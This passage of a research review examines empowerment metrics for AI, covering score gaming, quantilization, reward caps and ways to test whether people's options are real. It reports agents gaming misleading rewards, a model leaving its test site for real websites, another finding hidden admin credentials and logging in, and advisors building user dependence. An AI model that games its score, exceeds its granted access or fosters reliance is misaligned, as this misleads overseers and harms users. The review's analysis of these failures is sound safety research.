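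The robot can also gain more power than it gives people. Suppose it opens boxes of switches, most of which have labels that only it can read. It hands over the readable switches, keeps the others and moves on to the next box. If opening that box requires flipping the switches it kept, it flips them.

Heitzig and Potham also worry about errors in the robot's world model. The robot computes the score from its own predictions, so a model that overestimates what people can do produces a higher score. They call for independent testers to look for such errors. They say it is unclear whether the other side effects are undesirable, since these occur only when they raise total human power. That defense depends on the score measuring human power accurately, and the panel suggests that the score can be badly wrong.

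### What softness costs

Softness protects people least when the score is most wrong. If a useless panel scores 17 bits more than eight careers and the difference persists, a robot with β_r = 5 is 2⁸⁵ times as likely to choose the panel, so it is effectively a maximizer. With β_r = 0.1 it would be only about three times as likely to choose the panel, but it would also be only 1.07 times as likely to choose a real improvement of one bit.

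The number of available actions also affects how often the robot chooses badly. At β_r = 5, if one action is best and a thousand others each score one bit less, the robot takes one of the worse actions 97% of the time. Randomness can also do direct harm, as in a variation on the boxes where some switches destroy the world and a soft robot occasionally flips one by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it will make many such mistakes, but act less randomly so that it makes fewer.

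Marklund and colleagues analyze a different kind of softness, which weights each policy by its probability under a harmless starting distribution. A thousand bad actions then matter only if they are likely under that distribution. Developers of language models do something similar when they keep a model close to its earlier version during training. Marklund and colleagues note that such limits also reduce how much good a system can do.

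### Quantilization

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the actions in some trusted distribution, such as recorded human behavior. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer is useful because its probability of taking any action is at most 1/q times that action's probability under the trusted distribution. If one human assistant in 10,000 would build a useless panel, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 builds one at most once in 1,000 attempts. If unmeasured harm averages k under the trusted distribution, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer.

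A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what can go wrong when q is chosen badly. A system can produce three outputs, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest output ranks first even though it has the lowest true value.

| Share of outputs kept (q) | Average true value |
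|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 (same as maximizing) | 0.40 |

Moderate selection is better than imitation, but strict selection is worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. They also ask where the trusted distribution would come from. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that heavy-tailed errors could require a q of about a half even when the score is fairly accurate.

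Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball bouncing indefinitely between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human attempts, and they outperformed the maximizer on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much good the score can leave out, and that without this limit, imitation may have the better guarantee.

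For option counts, the trusted distribution matters even more than q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that an agent can do well by choosing at random among high-scoring states if few states have corrupted scores. But a panel of twenty switches turns each situation into about a million states, so a random choice among states would nearly always pick one with the panel. Human behavior is a safer trusted distribution, because people rarely build such things. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends its results on power-seeking to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, so randomness alone doesn't remove that tendency.

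The limit of 1/q holds for a whole plan only if the system quantilizes over whole plans. If it quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, a ten-step plan can become ten billion times as likely as before. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, although Carey's method of imitating the best attempts is an approximation.

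### Using the score as a limit

Instead of maximizing human power, a robot could pursue another task and avoid actions that reduce people's power. Heitzig and Potham suggest allowing an action only if

E[2^(−L′)] ≤ 2^(−ηP)/(1 − γ_r),

where L′ is the long-term score after the action and P is the population's present score. The right-hand side is what the left would be if present power lasted forever. Under this rule, the robot gains nothing by raising the score beyond the limit, so it has no reason to build ever larger panels.

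One problem is that the robot may have no permitted action, since a drought, for example, could reduce people's power whatever the robot did. Because the present level of power also serves as a baseline, the robot may interfere with changes that other people would cause. And if the task gives the robot a reason to close off careers, it can still offset the loss with a few switches.

Heitzig and Potham haven't tested this rule. The closest evidence concerns a cap on reward, a different mechanism based on the same hope that a bounded score isn't worth gaming. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents could also earn up to 0.75 extra reward per attempt for relieving artificial "needs", such as a need to pick things up. Some had a button that reset their needs without any work. Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training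 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

Under the reward, the best strategy was to press the button once or twice and then solve the task, but the agents never learned to do so. In one set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored success every time, while a penalty of 0.01 left it at 3 of 20. A limit may therefore work better with a penalty for the trick that gets around it, provided the designer knows the trick.

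### Mixing in what people seem to want

The most direct remedy for the panel is to give more weight to goals a person probably has. Heitzig and Potham propose replacing the plain sum over goals with a weighted one and updating the weights as the robot observes the person. The faster the weights update, the more the robot resembles an ordinary assistant that infers goals, and the fewer options it keeps open.

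Even rough information about a person's goals would help a great deal. Suppose a robot assigns a 99.9% probability to the person's goal being one of eight equally likely careers, and 0.1% to all the settings of the panel combined. Before the logarithm, keeping all eight careers open scores 0.999, while building the panel and leaving the person a single career scores 0.126. The robot no longer favors the panel, and it doesn't need to know which career the person wants.

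The drawback is that the robot can be wrong about which goals are plausible. If it gives no weight to a career that someone will want in ten years, it incurs no penalty for closing that career off. Similarly, Du and colleagues' goal-guessing assistant often failed when the correct goal was missing from its list. Giving every goal some weight guards against this, but the total weight on trivial goals has to stay small, however many there are. Heitzig and Potham leave this mix of weights for future work, so nobody has yet shown how to set the weights for real people.

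## Checking whether measured options are real

An observer can check a claim about people's options by finding out what those people can actually do, without deciding how much weight each goal deserves. But a system with a reason to raise its score may influence the people, the test and the records. A good check therefore relies on evidence that the system can't easily produce without giving people real options.

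### Letting people try to reach their own goals

The most direct check is to ask people what they want before they use the system, pick some of those goals at random, and watch people try to reach them. Idle switches add almost nothing to the result because hardly anyone asks for them. The encrypted keyboard fails this test immediately, as do options that people don't know about or can't carry out. If sixty people each attempt a goal and all succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 5%, since a higher rate would produce sixty successes in a row less than 5% of the time.

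Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to turn such results into bits. Let p be the share of people who attain their goal, and q the share who would attain it by chance. An analyst can estimate q by comparing each person's outcome with somebody else's goal. Then

floor = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the least information that the outcomes can carry about what people wanted, and empowerment must be at least as high. If there are ten equally common goals that don't overlap and 90% of people succeed, the floor is 2.54 bits. If the goals are so easy that 85% would succeed by chance, the same success rate gives only 0.016 bits. (The figure is useful only when p is above q, because always getting the wrong result also differs from chance.)

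Checking that people with different goals end up with different outcomes isn't enough, because they may not get the outcomes they want. If every button on a television remote selected the channel after the one on its label, someone watching the screen could work out which channel each viewer wanted, but no viewer would get it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments had neither this fault nor irrelevant controls, yet the measures still agreed on the best state only about half the time.

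Some goals take too long to test. An observer can't wait ten years to see whether someone becomes a surgeon, so they can test only an early step, such as getting an interview. A system could exploit this by making interviews easier to get without making the job easier to get. It could also help people more when it detected that it was being tested, or persuade them to want whatever it could easily provide.

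Asking people whether they feel more capable is cheaper but much less informative. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, and serious errors rarely changed how they used AI. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, and said AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains. Beacock and colleagues warn that such feelings may not lead to material or lasting gains.

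### Taking the help away

Repeating the test without the AI can reveal options that depend on its continued help. The test also needs a comparison group of people who never had the AI. Suppose people reach 80% of their goals with the AI's help, people who never had it reach 60%, and people who lose it after a year reach 45%. The help is useful while it lasts, but it has reduced what people can do without it.

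*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with fraction problems. For the first 12 problems, participants with an AI assistant solved more and gave up less often than a control group. Once the experimenters removed the assistant, the same participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, fewer than the control group, and skipped more. Part of the difference could come from participants who couldn't do fractions but had used the AI to get past the initial screening, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this. The first experiment covers a single session, so it can't show how much ability people lose over years.

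A drop in measured options after help is withdrawn isn't always bad. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count someone as disempowered if they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. That seems reasonable if GPS is dependable, but less so if one company can switch it off for anyone who displeases it.

The timing of the test matters too. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. A share ε of the person's behavior follows the advice, and each message changes that share:

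next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε starts at 10%, η is 0.05 and reliance doesn't fade, the share reaches 68% after twenty messages.

Oberman's advisor is rewarded for approval in each round. In one example, the advisor's best strategy never builds reliance if the relationship lasts fifteen rounds, but does if it lasts sixteen. A fifteen-round test would therefore miss an advisor that will later make people dependent. Checking messages one at a time wouldn't help either, since a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges a similar weakness in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges.

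Oberman calls the reliance equation a deliberate caricature, and the results are proved for an ideal advisor rather than observed in a real one. They are still a good reason to repeat the withdrawal test for as long as people use the system. Oberman also shows that resetting the advisor's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but this doesn't restore what people have already lost.

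### Comparing options held with options used

Another check compares the options people have with the ones they choose. A panel of twenty switches provides 20 bits of options, but if nobody touches it, people's choices have an entropy of zero. If a population spreads evenly over eight careers, its choices have an entropy of 3 bits. A large gap between the bits of options available and the entropy of people's choices suggests that many of the counted options are trivial, unknown or unusable.

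A gap between the options a system measures and the options people use doesn't prove that the unused options are fake, because people seldom use some of their most valuable options. If an average of one person in a thousand uses an appeals procedure each year, there is a 37% chance that nobody in a group of a thousand will use it in a given year. Having volunteers file trial appeals would show whether the procedure works. A system could also close the gap dishonestly by prompting people to use options of no value to them, such as flipping switches.

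Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, made a comparison of this kind for AI agents. They measured "effective empowerment", which is how much information an agent's actual actions carry about a later state:

effective empowerment = average of I(action; later state | present state).

Effective empowerment is calculated from the actions an agent actually tends to take, while ordinary empowerment uses the best possible distribution of actions. As Song and colleagues added boxes to a grid or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agents became worse at using the options they had. Their effective empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum, and their rewards fell too.

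Counting states doesn't work well when agents read and write ordinary language, because the same situation can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues' program converts text into lists of numbers that are similar for similar meanings. It then learns to score how well a later observation fits the present one, both with and without knowledge of the agent's action. Its estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In the grids and the puzzle, where the true values were available, the estimates had a rank correlation with them of between 0.80 and 0.94. When the descriptions varied in wording, the typical error in the grids was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

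### Watching for measures that disagree

Song and colleagues also tested four language models on realistic websites. Effective empowerment rose with task reward on three of the four types of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the agents could move around easily but had trouble reasoning about prices. Across all the sites, the correlation was 0.39.

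Two of the exceptions show how a score can rise without any useful control. On a discussion site, the model Qwen did poorly at its tasks but had a fairly high score. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the test site for real external websites, where it could reach many different pages unrelated to the task. In a simulated store, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages. All the models solved only 3 to 7% of the tasks, so there was little real skill to measure.

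Nobody had trained these agents to raise their empowerment, so the study can't show how the measure behaves under optimization. But if agents encounter error messages that inflate the score by accident, an optimizer would probably find them too. Comparing the score with task success exposed the problem in both cases. The two measures also disagreed on the shopping site, where the explanation seems harmless, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a problem.

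These scores measure the AI's control over its surroundings, not a person's, so they are more useful as a warning. Song and colleagues hid the login details for a site's administration panel on another page, and one model found them and logged in in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, against −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative value reflects estimation error, since true mutual information can't be below zero. An observer could track this score alongside a measure of people's options and look for periods when the score rises and people's options fall.

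Comparisons like these work best if developers keep some of the measures out of training. A held-out measure can still become a target if developers use it to choose which version to release. Suppose twenty versions are equally good and their test scores differ only by chance. The best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, so the developers need to test that version again with new people. A held-out measure also helps little if it has the same flaw as the one used in training, for example if both count idle switches.

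*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) could serve as a separate measure. An assistant can complete a request while taking over reasoning the user should have done, and the models tested scored relatively low on protecting users' agency and thinking. Every model failed one criterion about intruding on users' planning, so the benchmark's designers sensibly want to audit that criterion before blaming the models.

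### Training an assistant to leave decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* used an empowerment measure to train language models as programming assistants. The method cuts an existing program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the next stretch of text is. It trains the assistant to write the longest stretch for which

−log₂(probability of the stretch) < η.

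With η = 0.32, the assistant learns to write only stretches of text to which the model assigns a probability of at least 80%. The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about the future, so programmers lose little control by letting the assistant write it. This rules out important choices in predictable text, but unpredictable text may still contain only a trivial choice, such as the name of a variable.

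A language model called Gemma wrote the training data, which consisted of solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Gemma then played the programmer in a test on 554 other problems. With one of the assistants, it solved more than twice the share of problems that it solved with the best alternative. Training on Gemma's own text may have helped that assistant, but the method also did best when a different model played the programmer.

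Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

| Result | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
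| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 44 | 82 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but people may have preferred fewer and shorter interruptions, and the study didn't measure how many different programs they could write with each assistant. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulated test. At η = 4, the assistant learned from stretches with a probability as low as 6%.

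This training optimized the measure only weakly. The method selected text from existing programs once, before training began, and the assistant learned to imitate it. The assistant could never try unusual suggestions and keep the ones that scored highest, so it had no chance to find the equivalent of an idle switch.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is different from having few options. By this definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on personal values isn't disempowered, but someone with a thousand options may be if they send whatever message the AI drafts.

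A small language model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe cases included the AI confirming a user's delusions and making decisions for a user in many areas of life. The ratings mostly concern the potential for harm, because the researchers couldn't see what people did afterward. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. To study users' reactions, they analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

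| What the AI may distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where there were signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

The first two columns of figures come from the main sample. The ratings come from the separate sample, where the researchers found signs of distorted value judgments. These signs can be more common than severe potential because they also include cases with moderate potential.

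Such low rates are hard to measure precisely. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is weak evidence about rare errors. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would account for about two thirds of the reported rate for beliefs. But many people who regret following advice never return to tell the AI, so counts based on signs of actual harm are probably too low. The differences between topics are more convincing because they are large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

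The ratings are a real example of two measures conflicting. Users liked conversations that could undermine their judgment, and those who adopted false beliefs continued to like them. Only people who showed signs of distorted actions or value judgments, often including regret, gave lower ratings. A developer who trained a model to earn thumbs up might therefore reward replies that could undermine users' judgment. The data can't establish this, because people rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in the models, the users or the kinds of conversations people rated.

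Sharma and colleagues ran one test that did apply some optimization pressure. Developers often train language models with a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer. The researchers wrote 3,600 artificial conversations, kept the 360 most likely to produce disempowering replies, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the reply that the preference model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

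This is mildly reassuring about preference models, but choosing among 32 replies is light optimization. The turning point for this kind of sampling may come only after thousands of samples, so a stable result at 32 doesn't rule out problems at higher counts. The grader was also inconsistent, sometimes giving similar replies different labels. The selection raised predicted approval rather than a count of options, and none of these studies with language models tested what happens when a strong optimizer raises a measure of people's options.

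### Wishes that adapt and options that people share

People often stop wanting what they can't have, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Suppose 40 of the 100 young people in a town want to study abroad, which has become impossible, and everyone else can get what they want. A test of whether people can achieve their own goals gives a success rate of 60%. Ten years later, only 5 in 100 still want to study abroad, so the success rate is 95%, although nobody has gained an option. Asking newcomers, or people in similar towns, what they want would help reveal the loss. But an observer who tests goals the residents no longer have is also deciding what they ought to want.

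Testing each person's options separately can miss conflicts between people. If ten people are qualified for one job, each could get it if the others didn't apply, so ten separate tests could all show that the job is available. Testing them together would show that only one of them can get it. An assistant can also weaken a bystander's control without putting any place out of the bystander's reach. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* points out that the bystander may still end up in the same places, but because of what others do rather than through its own choices. An observer therefore has to check whether changing the bystander's actions would change the outcome.

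Adding up everyone's scores doesn't fully solve this. Suppose A and B have 3 bits of power each, and A gains another 7. With ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's population score rises from 2 bits to 2.99, even if B is now at A's mercy. The score would fall only if the model predicted that A would interfere with B enough to outweigh the gain.

People hold some options only as a group. In a country with a million voters, one vote almost never changes who governs, so each voter's individual ability to replace the government is close to zero. If elections ended, each voter's score would barely change, even though the voters together would have lost the ability to replace their government.
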